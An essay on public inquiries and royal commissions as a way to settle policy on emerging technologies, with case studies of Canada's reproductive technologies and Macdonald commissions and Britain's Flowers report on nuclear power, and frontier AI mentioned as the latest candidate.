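# Public inquiries and royal commissions as a way to agree policy on emerging technology risks

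## What a public inquiry is, and why hold one before a disaster

A public inquiry is a temporary body that a government appoints but does not direct. Its members gather evidence on a question and publish a report. Most inquiries look back at something that has gone wrong, such as a fire, a train crash, an outbreak of disease or a decision to go to war. A smaller number look forward, with ministers asking a group of outsiders what rules the country should have for something it only partly understands. Over the past half-century, these inquiries have covered embryo research, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The latest candidate is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

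Public inquiries advise but do not make laws. Their members work within terms of reference, the written instructions that set their questions, limits and deadline. After they report, ministers and legislators decide what to do with the advice.

### Six kinds of inquiry

The royal commission is the most formal kind of public inquiry in Commonwealth countries. The Crown or its local representative appoints the commissioners, mostly from outside government, on ministers' advice. Whether they can compel testimony depends on the country. In Australia, a royal commission is the highest form of inquiry the law offers and, according to the technology site techAU, has broad powers to gather information, request documents and call witnesses. In Britain, the House of Commons Library lists royal commissions separately from statutory inquiries, and commissioners rely on voluntary testimony unless Parliament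 passes an act to help them. *Public inquiries*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes a long shift away from royal commissions in Britain, while the number of public inquiries launched rose from 41 in the twenty years before 2005 to 63 since.

Most of those are statutory inquiries. A minister sets one up under the Inquiries Act 2005 and picks the chair, who can compel testimony and documents and take evidence on oath. The minister can also remove the chair or end the inquiry, though no minister has ever done either. Judges or former judges have chaired 64% of the inquiries launched since 1990.

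A departmental committee is less formal. A minister asks a group of outsiders to advise one department, and they have no power to compel anyone to give evidence. The Warnock Committee, which advised the British government on human embryo research in the 1980s, was a departmental committee.

Legislatures also hold inquiries, though these stretch the definition a little because the government does not appoint them. A parliamentary committee consists of legislators, usually from several parties, who take evidence and report to their chamber. For example, the House of Lords' *Statutory Inquiries Committee* examined how well the Inquiries Act works, published a report and received a formal government response. Such a report has no legal force of its own. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a note for businesses by the law firm Piper Alderman, makes this point about one Australian example.

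Germany's Enquete commission, which the Bundestag, the federal parliament, created in 1969, mixes legislators with outside experts. Heyer and Liening (2004), in *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages*, trace it to a worry that ministries had surrounded themselves with scientific advisers while parliament was coming to rely on opinion polls and trade associations. As of 2022, a quarter of the Bundestag's members could require it to set up a commission, so a governing majority could not block one (Bundestag, *Enquete-Kommissionen*, 2022). The experts can vote, table motions and write dissents on the same terms as the deputies. In the years before 2004, the commissions had 22 to 26 members, of whom 11 to 13 were experts. But a deputy always chairs, spokespeople for the party groups prepare the agenda without the experts, and most of the experts watch from the visitors' gallery when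 the Bundestag debates the report.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the national commission that Congress creates by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts over 170 since 1989. It defines them as independent, temporary bodies for which members of Congress choose some or all of the commissioners, and which report to Congress, often with a copy to the president. Presidents also appoint commissions, but those normally report only to the president or an agency head. The powers of congressional commissions vary by statute. *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022) found that Congress commonly lets them hold hearings and obtain information from government agencies, but only occasionally gives them subpoena power, the legal power to demand testimony or documents.

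| Body | Who appoints it | Power to compel evidence | Who sits on it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal commission | The Crown or its representative, on ministers' advice | Yes in Australia; in Britain only with a special act | Judges, academics and other public figures | The Crown, in practice the government |
| Statutory inquiry (UK) | A minister | Yes, including evidence on oath | A chair, usually a judge or lawyer, sometimes with a panel | The minister |
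| Departmental committee (UK) | A minister | No | Outside experts and lay people | The minister |
| Parliamentary committee | The legislature | Usually, at least on paper | Legislators from several parties | The chamber, with a government reply to follow |
| Enquete commission (Germany) | The Bundestag, on the party groups' nominations | No | Deputies and outside experts | The Bundestag |
| National commission (US) | Congress, sometimes jointly with the executive | Occasionally | Experts, current or former officials, members of the public | Congress, or Congress and the president |

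### Looking forward and looking back

An inquiry's legal form matters less than the question it has to answer. Jason Beer KC, whom the Institute for Government calls Britain's leading authority on public inquiries, says an investigative inquiry has three questions to answer: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and how to stop it happening again. All three assume that something has already happened. A policy inquiry considers what should be done in future, and there may not have been any event to investigate.

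German law separates the two kinds of inquiry. Article 44 of the constitution provides for committees that take evidence in public, usually on some alleged failing in the federal government or administration. Enquete commissions prepare decisions on large and important subjects, and Heyer and Liening stress that they do not investigate scandals. Elsewhere one form serves both purposes, and an inquiry's label is not a reliable guide to its purpose. The Congressional Research Service lists the commission on the September 11 attacks under "policy commissions", along with one on North American energy. When South Australia announced a forward-looking royal commission on AI in 2026, techAU expressed some surprise, since governments usually appoint one after something has gone wrong.

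Assigning blame slows an inquiry down. A British inquiry must send a warning letter to anyone its report will criticise and give them a chance to respond (a process called Maxwellisation), and a parallel police investigation can prevent witnesses from giving evidence. According to the Institute for Government, completed British inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average, and statutory ones took twice as long as non-statutory ones. Some of that gap is probably due to harder subjects rather than heavier procedure, but a policy inquiry that accuses nobody can still skip the warning letters.

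The disadvantage of holding an inquiry before a disaster is that it cannot subpoena evidence of a harm that has not happened yet. It can still subpoena existing documents and test results that a company would rather keep to itself.

Expert panels and citizens' assemblies also look forward. An expert panel brings together specialists to assess what is known, and does not normally negotiate compromises between competing values. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lot, so that the group roughly resembles the population, then brief them and ask them to vote on recommendations. A policy inquiry borrows from both, since its members commission research and also listen to non-specialists. But ministers or legislators choose those members for their standing as well as their knowledge, hoping that politicians will find it hard to dismiss a report that such people have all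 signed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual argument for acting before a disaster comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know it has or will have them and can still change the technology, but that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known line on the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time everyone can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

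The philosopher Marvin Croy put this into the form of an explicit argument. In outline, Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, has it run as follows:

1. People can try to control a technology early, by predicting its consequences, or late, by reacting to consequences as they appear.
2. The early attempt fails because the predictions are unreliable.
3. The late attempt fails because the technology has become rigid.
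4. So the attempt to control it fails either way.

Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 anyone could have changed its design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain and the car is very hard to change. He called the first situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn. Technologies become hard to change through entrenchment, as they grow to depend on one another and altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, adds a political reason, which is that people who have built livelihoods and interests around a technology obstruct control once it is clear what control would be desirable.

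The case for an early inquiry is that a technology is easier to control while it is young. Few firms or jobs depend on it, political parties may not have taken positions on it, and legislators can choose between rules without much disruption. If legislators wait for a disaster, they will know more, but people will have been hurt and some of the choices will be gone.

The main difficulty with holding an inquiry before a disaster is that commissioners can't predict the future any better than anyone else. A commission on the motor car in 1908 could have heard good evidence on speed and dust, but no witness could have told it about leaded petrol. AI presents the same difficulty. According to *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, the risks to society are hard to forecast until companies have deployed the systems at scale.

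Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to stop trying to predict and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it without great loss. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that this means, among other things, keeping several technical options alive, favouring low fixed costs, and being wary of a few very large installations where many small ones would do. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes flexible regulation and early study of the different futures a technology might bring. An inquiry could contribute to either, since its members can recommend a rule with a review date and compare possible futures.

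Croy identified a problem with Collingridge's remedy. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, estimating the cost of monitoring air pollution was as impossible as foreseeing the pollution. So Collingridge needs some of the prediction he ruled out. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. Nobody in 1990 could predict everything that would follow from a switch to electric cars, but people could forecast the consequences much more accurately than anyone in 1908 could for the motor car. This seems right, and it is why an early inquiry has a chance of working. The commissioners need only enough foresight to rank the dangers and say what would count as a warning sign, which is much less than a forecast. Some of that foresight can come from outside the technology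 at hand, since on Genus and Stirling's reading of Collingridge, the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may concern a whole class of similar decisions.

Other parts of Collingridge's thinking fit inquiries less well. He wanted scrutiny of a technology to continue as long as debate was possible, whereas an inquiry reports once and dissolves. He also distrusted expert advisers, whom he thought too optimistic and too close to the large organisations that commission them. He expected experts to disagree and did not mind if they argued openly for a side. Public hearings with opposing experts suit that view better than a closed panel does. But, as Genus and Stirling complain, he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology or how to give those people influence.

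*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with a "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and concludes that traditional deliberation is ill-equipped for the speed and complexity of AI. The paper uses this as a premise for its own method of analysing proposals, and the passage doesn't test it. The worry is still fair, because if an inquiry takes three years, a technology can move from the first horn of the dilemma to the second before it reports.

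### Three tests of success

An inquiry into a disaster succeeds, at least in part, if it establishes what happened. A policy inquiry needs other measures, of which three matter most. The first is agreement, both among the commissioners and more widely among the parties, experts and affected groups who gave evidence. The second is adoption, which means that a government or legislature turned the advice into law or practice. The third is durability, which means that the rule lasted, especially through a change of government. An inquiry that meets all three has produced a policy consensus.

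A report can pass one test and fail another because different people decide each one, at different times. The commissioners decide whether they agree on recommendations, but not whether those recommendations are adopted. Whether they last depends partly on future governments.

Enquete commissions can reach agreement without their recommendations being adopted. Their members work hard to agree on a common text because, as Heyer and Liening explain, a report carries more political weight the more of it they agree on. The Bundestag then debates the report and either takes note of it or refers it to the standing committees, often with too little of the electoral term left to do more, though some recommendations come back in the next term. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service notes that bipartisan commissions in Washington may make advice more acceptable to politicians, but that critics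 say decision-makers mostly ignore it. Both could be true, since a politician can find a recommendation acceptable and still never act on it.

Members of a commission may also agree on less than it appears. Enquete members usually agree on the analysis, but they split much more often over what parliament should do. If they avoid a split by wording their recommendations vaguely enough for everyone to sign, ministers have no definite policy to adopt.

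Governments also adopt recommendations without agreement. A government with a secure majority can enact the advice of a divided inquiry, but the rule then has weak protection once that majority goes. Adoption can also be partial. The Institute for Government counted 3,175 recommendations from 54 British inquiries between 1990 and 2024, about 59 each, which makes it easy for ministers to accept only the easy ones. And adoption is poor evidence of influence if a minister appointed the inquiry to recommend what the government already meant to do.

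Durability is the hardest test to interpret. Rules become entrenched much as technologies do, and a rule may survive because firms have built their business around it or because nobody enforces it. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, so a rule that no government ever changes would also worry him. A sensible test of whether a rule has lasted is whether later governments keep its central limit while changing the details as evidence comes in. The rule has failed if they repeal the limit or leave it in law without enforcing it.

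## Choosing the commissioners, the questions and the deadline

Before an inquiry hears any evidence, ministers decide who will sit on it, what it may ask, what it can spend and when it must finish. Each decision makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. If the commissioners later want more time or a wider remit, they have to ask the ministers who set the limits.

### The chair and the members

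The chair runs the meetings and usually directs the staff, who plan the research and hire the people to do it, so a chair can shape a report without outvoting anyone. Prasser (2023), an Australian policy scholar, faults his country's royal commissions for relying too heavily on current and former judges, and for being adversarial, expensive and slow. Judges are trained to find out who did what, but whether a country should permit research on embryos is a different sort of question. Britain gave it to a committee chaired by a philosopher, Mary Warnock. A scientist from the field can understand the evidence without help, but may have colleagues whose work the report would restrict.

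Ministers can choose the other members for their expertise or to represent particular groups. Experts with similar training will probably agree sooner, but the groups left out have little reason to accept their conclusions. Including representatives of those groups brings their disputes into the commission, which makes agreement slower but more valuable if members reach it. Whether a faction that loses an argument can stop the work altogether depends on the voting and quorum rules.

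### Questions, powers, money and time

Terms of reference can exclude a subject, as those of South Australia's AI commission do, but the wording of the questions they include matters as much. If ministers ask how to regulate a technology, commissioners will find it awkward to reply that nobody should use it. A wide mandate lets commissioners discover that ministers had overlooked the important question, but it takes longer to cover and produces more recommendations for a government to choose among.

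An inquiry's methods also limit the answers it can reach. *Prefiguring truth* (2026), an article on the inquiry into London's Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, argues that the inquiry's ways of establishing truth favoured some kinds of explanation and excluded others. A policy inquiry runs the same risk if, for example, it has money for laboratory studies but none for interviews with patients.

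A research budget lets commissioners gather new evidence, while a power to compel evidence only gives them access to facts that somebody already holds. Without a budget, they must rely on published work and on submissions, which come mostly from organisations that can afford to write them. A short deadline has much the same effect, but a long one raises the chance that an election will bring in ministers who never asked for the advice.

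### Why governments appoint inquiries

Governments sometimes appoint an inquiry because they don't know what to do. Gary Banks, a former chair of Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, distinguishes inquiries into how to design a policy, such as paid parental leave, from inquiries into what approach to take in the first place, as with greenhouse gases or an ageing population. He accepts that governments also appoint inquiries to put off a decision, but he sees this as a matter of timing and thinks deferring action is often good for everyone. That view is too relaxed for an emerging technology because, if Collingridge was right about entrenchment, a few years' delay can remove some of the options.

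Ministers may also want to share the blame for an unpopular decision or shift it to their predecessors, but an independent inquiry is an unreliable way to do this. Canada's Liberal government set up the Somalia Inquiry to examine events under the previous Conservative government, then shut it down before an election. *Establishing a Commission of Inquiry* suggests that the steady bad news from the hearings was hurting the Liberals anyway.

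Governments also appoint inquiries to gain legitimacy. Prasser wrote in 2022 that they come under pressure to do so because people see inquiries as transparent, expert and independent at a time when trust in government seems to be falling. *Royal Commissions in Australia* (Prasser, 2006) notes that a royal commission brings both prestige and statutory powers. A minister may want the prestige but have little use for the powers. In 2023 Prasser still defended inquiries as an "institution of last resort", but the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, complains that they have become an institution of first response. By its count, conservative governments appointed seven royal commissions between 1949 and 1972, and the Whitlam Labor government that followed appointed 13. Need alone is unlikely to explain the increase, though a reforming government does have more questions to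 ask.

Adam Ashforth, who studied South African commissions on the "native question", argued in his 1990 article "Reckoning schemes of legitimation" that commissions do make policy but are also rituals in which a state presents its power as a reasoned response to facts. He described three phases. In the investigative phase, the commission invites some groups to speak and so recognises them as legitimate voices. In the persuasive phase, the government uses the published report to win people over. In the archival phase, later writers rely on the report as a record. Africa Is Country's *The myth of the apolitical commission* (2023) makes a similar argument about Britain after 1833, when commissions became part of a state that justified its power by claiming objective knowledge.

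Ministers rarely admit to the less flattering motives, so these have to be inferred from what they do. A government that wants to learn will pay for new research, hold back its own position and keep some officials free to work on a response. One that wants delay has no use for an interim report and may well set a deadline just after the next election. A long deadline and a large research budget are consistent with either motive. A government worried about blame would probably appoint members from several parties, and its ministers would later quote the commission instead of defending the policy themselves. Legitimation is harder to detect. The best sign is that the commission recommended, unchanged, a policy the government had drafted before appointing it, but outsiders may not learn this until the cabinet papers open decades later.

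Ashforth's claim is harder to test this way because it concerns what commissions do, whatever ministers intended. A fairer test is whether the groups with a stake in the matter come to trust the result.

### Canada's Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. Canadian clinics soon offered the treatment with little regulation. A coalition that included the National Action Committee on the Status of Women, the umbrella body of the Canadian women's movement, lobbied for a royal commission. According to *The Federal Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies*, the coalition also drafted a mandate and proposed some forty candidates for commissioner. In October 1989 Brian Mulroney's Progressive Conservative government appointed the Royal Commission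 on New Reproductive Technologies, with Patricia Baird, a paediatrician and medical geneticist, as chair.

The government gave the Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies an enormous mandate. According to the commission's report, *Proceed with Care* (1993), the government asked it to study current and potential developments and their social, ethical, health, research, legal and economic implications. The mandate specifically included the causes and prevention of infertility, IVF, prenatal screening, genetic manipulation, sex selection, embryo experiments, fetal tissue transplants, surrogacy, court intervention in pregnancy and the patenting of human material. *Is Care Enough?* (1994), a law-journal review, compared this to asking the commissioners to report on the meaning of life. The last clause, which asked what "policies and safeguards should be applied", leaned towards managing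 the technologies rather than refusing them.

The commissioners held hearings across the country, opened free telephone lines and commissioned work from more than 300 scholars in over 70 disciplines, which filled 15 volumes. They counted more than 40,000 participants, apparently including about 15,000 who took part in surveys, interviews or focus groups. In *On reproductive technologies*, the civil liberties association BCCLA credited them with "an enormous range of information", whether or not one accepted their conclusions. Daley's history thesis on the commission, *The Politics of "Choice"* (2011), puts the budget at 24.7 million Canadian dollars. Louise Vandelac, one of the original commissioners, told a newspaper that the commission had cost 28 million.

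The trouble began when four commissioners (Vandelac, Maureen McTeer, Martin Hébert and Bruce Hatfield) wanted to know how Baird was setting the research agenda, spending the budget, awarding contracts and hiring staff. By Daley's account, they asked repeatedly to discuss this without staff in the room, and Baird refused. They had written to the government's most senior official by June 1990, eight months after the appointment. When that failed, they boycotted meetings, and the commission lost its quorum.

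The four were a majority of the original seven commissioners. Mulroney appointed two more, Susan McCutcheon and Bartha Maria Knoppers, which restored the quorum and left the four in the minority. On 6 December 1991 the four sued the government and Baird, claiming that she had shut them out of the important decisions. Ten days later the government dismissed them, saying it had to protect the commission's "continued viability".

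Daley relies heavily on the dismissed members and their allies, and she concedes that some of the anonymous staff accounts she uses may reflect hostility to those in charge. Her description of Baird as authoritarian is therefore one side's view. She also writes that the dismissals left no men and nobody from Quebec. She is right that no men were left, but the biographical notes in *Proceed with Care* list Knoppers as a law professor at the University of Montreal. Still, these events show that the founding documents had not settled who controlled the research, or at least not in a way that the members accepted.

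The commission lost its sponsors over the dismissals. The National Action Committee called for a boycott and urged the government to disband the commission. Groups for disabled women and for infertile people had already complained that they had no seat on it. The Social Science Federation of Canada asked how the commission awarded contracts and reviewed research, got no satisfactory answer and publicly questioned the integrity of the work. If commissions give policy legitimacy in the way Ashforth described, this one had lost much of its ability to do so two years before it reported.

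Mulroney's motives remain unclear. His government had cut the National Action Committee's funding and refused to attend its annual lobbying sessions from 1987 to 1991, yet he gave the committee's coalition what it wanted. One writer in the Canadian Medical Association's journal later called the commission a smokescreen for inaction elsewhere. But the research budget and the rescue of the quorum suggest that the government wanted to learn. Ministers who only wanted delay could have left the commission without a quorum, although they may have rescued it just to avoid the embarrassment of a collapse.

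### What the commission recommended

The final report appeared in November 1993, after two extensions of the deadline. It ran to 1,275 pages and made 293 recommendations, according to *Reproductive Technologies*, a summary for Canadian parliamentarians. The two most important were that Parliament should criminalise some practices and create a permanent National Reproductive Technologies Commission of 12 members to license everything else. The crimes would include paying for surrogacy, selling eggs, sperm or embryos, and using embryos in cloning research. The licensed activities would include IVF clinics, prenatal diagnosis and embryo research within 14 days of fertilisation.

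The commissioners rejected the general moratorium that some witnesses had asked for. They argued that it would deprive informed patients of useful treatment and lead Canada to import the results of research it had banned.

Five commissioners signed the report, but one of them, Suzanne Scorsone, who worked for the Catholic Archdiocese of Toronto, added six dissenting opinions. With their reasoning, these run to more than ninety pages. So even after four critics had gone, the commissioners agreed on less than the five signatures suggest.

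The dismissals may have affected how the report was received more than what it said. McTeer complained that Baird treated the issues as "questions of management". But the National Action Committee had asked for tight regulation and a ban on surrogacy, and the report largely recommended both. The committee still attacked the report for ignoring disabled women and for not examining the commercial interests behind the technologies.

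### From report to Act to court

The Conservatives lost the October 1993 election a few weeks before the commissioners submitted their report, so it went to a Liberal government that had not commissioned it. According to *Legal Status at the Federal Level of Assisted Human Reproduction in Canada* (Norris and Tiedemann, 2011), the health minister asked doctors and researchers in 1995 to observe a voluntary moratorium on nine practices, and in 1996 the government introduced a bill to ban them and promised a second bill on licensing. The first bill died when Parliament dissolved in April 1997, the second was never introduced, and no new draft law appeared until May 2001. The next month, more than seven years after she had reported, Baird testified to a parliamentary health committee as its only witness of the day (House of Commons of Canada, 2001).

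The Assisted Human Reproduction Act became law on 29 March 2004. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010), Justices LeBel and Deschamps called the process "particularly long and arduous" and counted five earlier bills that had failed to pass. The Act followed the commission's two-part plan by banning some activities and creating an agency to license others.

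Quebec challenged the second part. In Canada the provinces run hospitals and oversee medical practice, while the federal Parliament controls criminal law. Parliament also has a residual power over "peace, order and good government", which the courts let it use for matters of national concern. *Proceed with Care* had based its licensing scheme mainly on that residual power. It argued that reproductive technologies were a distinct and indivisible subject, and that if even one province allowed commercial surrogacy, people from other provinces would travel there. The federal government instead defended the Act in court as criminal law.

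The nine judges split four, four and one. Chief Justice McLachlin and three others read the Act as a set of prohibitions on harmful conduct, with licences to permit harmless cases. LeBel, Deschamps and two others replied that assisted reproduction was not an evil to be suppressed, and that the commission itself had distinguished the practices it wanted to ban from those it only wanted to regulate. They saw the licensing rules as health regulation, which belonged to the provinces. Justice Cromwell, with the deciding vote, upheld a few of the disputed sections, including those on donors' consent and minimum age, and struck down most of the licensing scheme. Mitchell, in *Not a General Regulatory Power*, reads the ruling as a sign that most of the judges had grown uneasy about using criminal law as a general tool of regulation.

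In 2012 Parliament repealed the invalid sections and abolished the agency, which had existed for six years. The bans on cloning and on paying surrogates, which Quebec had never contested, stayed in force. There has been little enforcement. Norris and Tiedemann identified one prosecution up to 2015, in which a fertility consultant and her company paid 60,000 dollars in fines.

### Where the delay came from

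The commission took four of the fourteen and a half years between its appointment and the Act. Some of that time went on the internal dispute and some on the breadth of the mandate. A narrower inquiry with clear rules about who controlled the research would probably have finished sooner.

Later governments were responsible for most of the other ten years. The least progress came from 1997 to 2001, when ministers issued discussion papers but had no bill before Parliament. Quebec's lawsuit came years later, so it can't explain this delay, though federal officials may already have been wary of the provinces. The size of the report is also a weak explanation, because its two main recommendations were easy to separate and the government did separate them in 1996. The commission's damaged reputation probably contributed more to the delay. The women's groups that had campaigned for an inquiry were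 not going to campaign for its report, so ministers risked little politically by not acting on it.

The division of powers was the main cause of delay after 2004, but not the only one. The government took two years to set up the agency. By the time the Quebec Court of Appeal ruled against the Act in 2008, the government had made only one set of regulations, on consent, and it then suspended work on more until the Supreme Court decided. Even the sections that survived took years to implement. *Reference Re Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, an online encyclopedia entry, dates the rules on donor sperm and eggs and on repaying surrogates' expenses to 2020.

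The commissioners also bear some responsibility for the legal outcome, because they knew that health was largely provincial and still chose a single national regulator. Nobody can say whether the residual power would have saved it, but four judges saw the licensing rules as a provincial matter and might well have rejected an argument based on that power too. The federal government had made an earlier mistake by appointing the commission alone. If it had asked the provinces to appoint the members and write the terms of reference jointly, Quebec might have refused, but the commissioners would then have known in 1989 that they needed a plan that could work without Quebec's consent.

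## How a commission's research produces agreed facts

The commissioners who fought Patricia Baird over her research programme had good reason to care about it. Commissioners often work part-time and few know the whole subject, so they depend on studies that others have planned, paid for and summarised. When the research goes well, it produces agreed facts, meaning findings that opponents stop disputing even if they still disagree about what to do. For instance, two parties could accept that cutting a tariff would close some factories and make others more productive, and still vote differently on the cut.

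### From terms of reference to recommendations

The work starts with research directors, whom the chair usually picks from universities, one for each discipline. They break the terms of reference into questions that a researcher could answer in a year or two. The choice of disciplines matters because it affects which questions get studied. For a new kind of reactor, an economist will estimate what its electricity would cost and a lawyer will examine who pays after an accident, but neither is likely to find out whether people living nearby would trust the operator.

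The directors then choose authors for the studies, agree on methods and send drafts to outside readers. On a disputed question, a careful director hires two people who are likely to disagree, because commissioners who read only one of them won't know which conclusions depend on a contestable assumption.

Publishing the studies lets outsiders check them, which does more good if the studies come out before the hearings. A manufacturer can then testify that a model gets her industry wrong, and the researchers can correct it. If the studies come out with the final report, her objection comes too late to change it. Testimony can also raise problems that nobody thought to study, although commissioners can't judge from one vivid story how common a problem is.

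The commissioners draw up their recommendations last, and these require judgement as well as research. A finding that a chemical harms one person in a million supports a ban only if someone also judges that risk to be too high. If the commissioners don't separate the finding from the judgement, critics can easily reject both.

Rival parties have some reason to accept a commission's facts when they would reject a ministry's or a company's. A ministry has a policy to defend, and its minister can usually decide which studies to publish. A company has a product to sell and may be the only organisation able to test it, as AI laboratories often are. Commissioners should have neither interest, and if they come from several parties, each party has someone it trusts who has seen the evidence. A commission can also show sceptics where its facts came from, as Canada's Macdonald Commission did by listing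 its submissions, hearing participants, research studies and staff at the back of its report. But none of this helps if the losing side believes that the chair hired researchers to get a particular answer.

### The Macdonald Commission

That is the main accusation against Canada's Royal Commission on the Economic Union and Development Prospects for Canada, which Donald Macdonald chaired from 1982 to 1985. It studied the economy rather than a technology, but it is the largest example of a commission built around research.

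Pierre Trudeau's Liberal government created the Macdonald Commission in November 1982, as Canada was coming out of a severe recession. Macdonald, a former Liberal finance minister, recalls in a chapter of *Prospects for Canada* (Laidler and Robson, 2005) that a senior official came to his house and asked him to study barriers to trade between the provinces. The finished terms of reference filled three pages. Macdonald learned much later that the government's advisers also wanted a commission to look at a range of other problems for which they had no clear solutions. In *Of Leaps of Faith and Policy Change*, the political scientist Gregory Inwood (2010) counts 200 questions in the terms, to be answered by 13 commissioners with a budget of about 22 million Canadian dollars.

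Macdonald appointed three research directors to cover economics, politics and law. About 300 researchers started right away and wrote studies that filled 72 volumes. The commissioners began touring the country to hear witnesses in the autumn of 1983. The studies were still coming out when the commissioners summarised their conclusions in the Macdonald Commission's *Report Highlights*, so most witnesses cannot have read the studies.

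The three-volume report appeared in September 1985. Its most famous recommendation was a free-trade agreement with the United States. The two countries would cut tariffs to zero over ten years, with extra time for Canada to adjust. A joint trade commission would take over the emergency duties each country imposed on the other's goods, and detailed codes of conduct would govern other barriers. The commissioners also wanted a programme of about 4 billion dollars to help workers, rather than firms, adapt.

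By then Brian Mulroney's Progressive Conservatives were in power. Mulroney had rejected free trade when he ran for the party leadership, but his government took up the recommendation almost at once. Inwood repeats an official's recollection of the meeting where this happened. Mulroney lost track of the economic arguments, fetched the report from his office and settled the matter by pointing out that a Liberal had recommended free trade while the Liberal leader opposed it. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, who chaired the commission mattered more to Mulroney than its 72 volumes.

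The two governments signed an agreement in January 1988, and whether to go through with it was the main issue in Canada's election that November. Macdonald co-chaired a business-backed coalition that supported the agreement. Inwood writes that 60% of voters chose parties opposed to it, though the figure in the official results is closer to 57%. The Conservatives still kept their majority because Canada elects its members of Parliament by district. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1989. Five years later, a new Liberal government brought in a successor agreement that included Mexico.

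The recommendation was adopted and survived a change of government, but it was much less successful at producing agreement. The commissioners had wanted rules that would shield Canadian exporters from American trade sanctions, but the economist Daniel Trefler complained in 2005 that the rules Canada got failed to do so for softwood lumber. Barriers between the provinces, the original reason for the inquiry, hardly changed.

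### Economists against the hearings

Inwood argues in *Continentalizing Canada* (2005), a book based partly on interviews with people who had worked on the commission, that the economists' research outweighed what the public had said. The commission received written submissions from more than 1,100 groups and individuals and heard over 750 presentations. By his count, nearly all the non-business groups that discussed economic strategy opposed free trade or preferred something else, and so did close to half of the business organisations.

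The research, by contrast, favoured free trade. According to Inwood, the directors hired almost no economic nationalists, and the advice on free trade was so one-sided that two political scientists had to be brought in to write counter-arguments. He thinks economists prevailed partly because they alone seemed to offer definite policies backed by tested models. Political scientists who feared for Canadian sovereignty had no comparable figures to show the commissioners. The commissioners ignored most of the other research, partly because there was too much of it.

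Research outside economics drew this kind of complaint too. David Haglund, of Queen's University, found the three volumes on international political economy biased towards "neo-realist" analysis, which stresses competition for power between states. Nearly all their studies were pessimistic about Canada's place in the world, and he thought they paid too little attention to the security arrangements behind post-war trade.

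Macdonald's conduct makes Inwood's charge harder to dismiss. The Canadian Book Review Annual's *Continentalizing Canada* recounts that on 19 November 1984 he advised Canadians to take a "leap of faith" into free trade. The commission was still working then, and its report came out ten months later. Inwood adds that a small group of senior staff around Macdonald controlled the drafting, and that most of the other commissioners had little influence.

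Much also counts in the commission's favour. Robson's introduction to the anniversary volume praises the quality of the research and the reasoned tone of the report, and gives the commission some credit for Canada's later economic improvement. The government had not planned the result either. Inwood himself reports that the officials who drafted the terms of reference did not include free trade with the United States. Macdonald had been an interventionist minister who helped to create a state oil company and ran wage and price controls. He said he changed his mind because state-led programmes had failed to deliver growth, whereas Inwood attributes the change to the years he then spent among corporate executives. Macdonald reviewed the book in *Choosing Free Trade* (2005), where he defended the policy but acknowledged that the interviews were a unique resource.

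Inwood's count of submissions is weaker evidence than it looks. People who write to a commission are mostly organised and already have a view, so a tally of their letters doesn't measure public opinion, and a majority of them can be wrong about what a tariff does. His evidence about the hiring and the early announcement is much stronger. The programme probably could not have produced a different answer on free trade once nearly everyone working on the question shared the same starting point and the chair had publicly taken a position. Economic models also could not settle how much dependence on the United States Canadians should accept in return for higher incomes, a question many of the witnesses had come to discuss.

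### A commission that stayed

Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution sat from 1970 to 2011 and was instructed to advise on pollution, on whether research into it was adequate, and on "the future possibilities of danger to the environment". *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution* (Lawton, Owens and Eddy, 2006) reports that the commission then had 14 part-time members from the natural and social sciences, including some with experience of industry and farming. Members typically served for about six years and spoke for themselves, not for any organisation. They normally chose their own subjects, and by then ministers had chosen for them only three times in 36 years.

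The commission had a small secretariat and no large research staff like Macdonald's. Its members read the existing literature, visited sites, held seminars and questioned witnesses. Their facts therefore came mostly from other people's research, and they added a judgement, drawing on several disciplines, about how far to trust it.

#### Nuclear power, 1976

The best-known result is the *Sixth report* (1976), on nuclear power, usually called the Flowers report after the chair, Sir Brian Flowers, a nuclear physicist who had worked on both the British weapons programme and the civil one. The members did not want to abandon nuclear power and were broadly satisfied with radiation safety standards. But they thought it would be wrong to commit future generations to fission on a massive scale without proof "beyond reasonable doubt that at least one method exists for the safe isolation" of the waste.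 The passage, which the campaign group CCNR reproduces in *Nuclear Wastes*, became known as the Flowers criterion. The members also worried about fast reactors, because terrorists or foreign governments might get hold of their plutonium fuel.

Eight months later, Peter Shore, the environment secretary, told the Commons that the government accepted most of the recommendations (Hansard, 1977). Ministers agreed to deal with the waste problem before undertaking any large expansion of the kind the commission had in mind. Responsibility for waste policy would move from the energy department to Shore and the Scottish and Welsh secretaries, who would also take over the Atomic Energy Authority's waste research budget. A new advisory committee would report to Parliament every year. Shore put off a decision on a proposed national waste disposal corporation.

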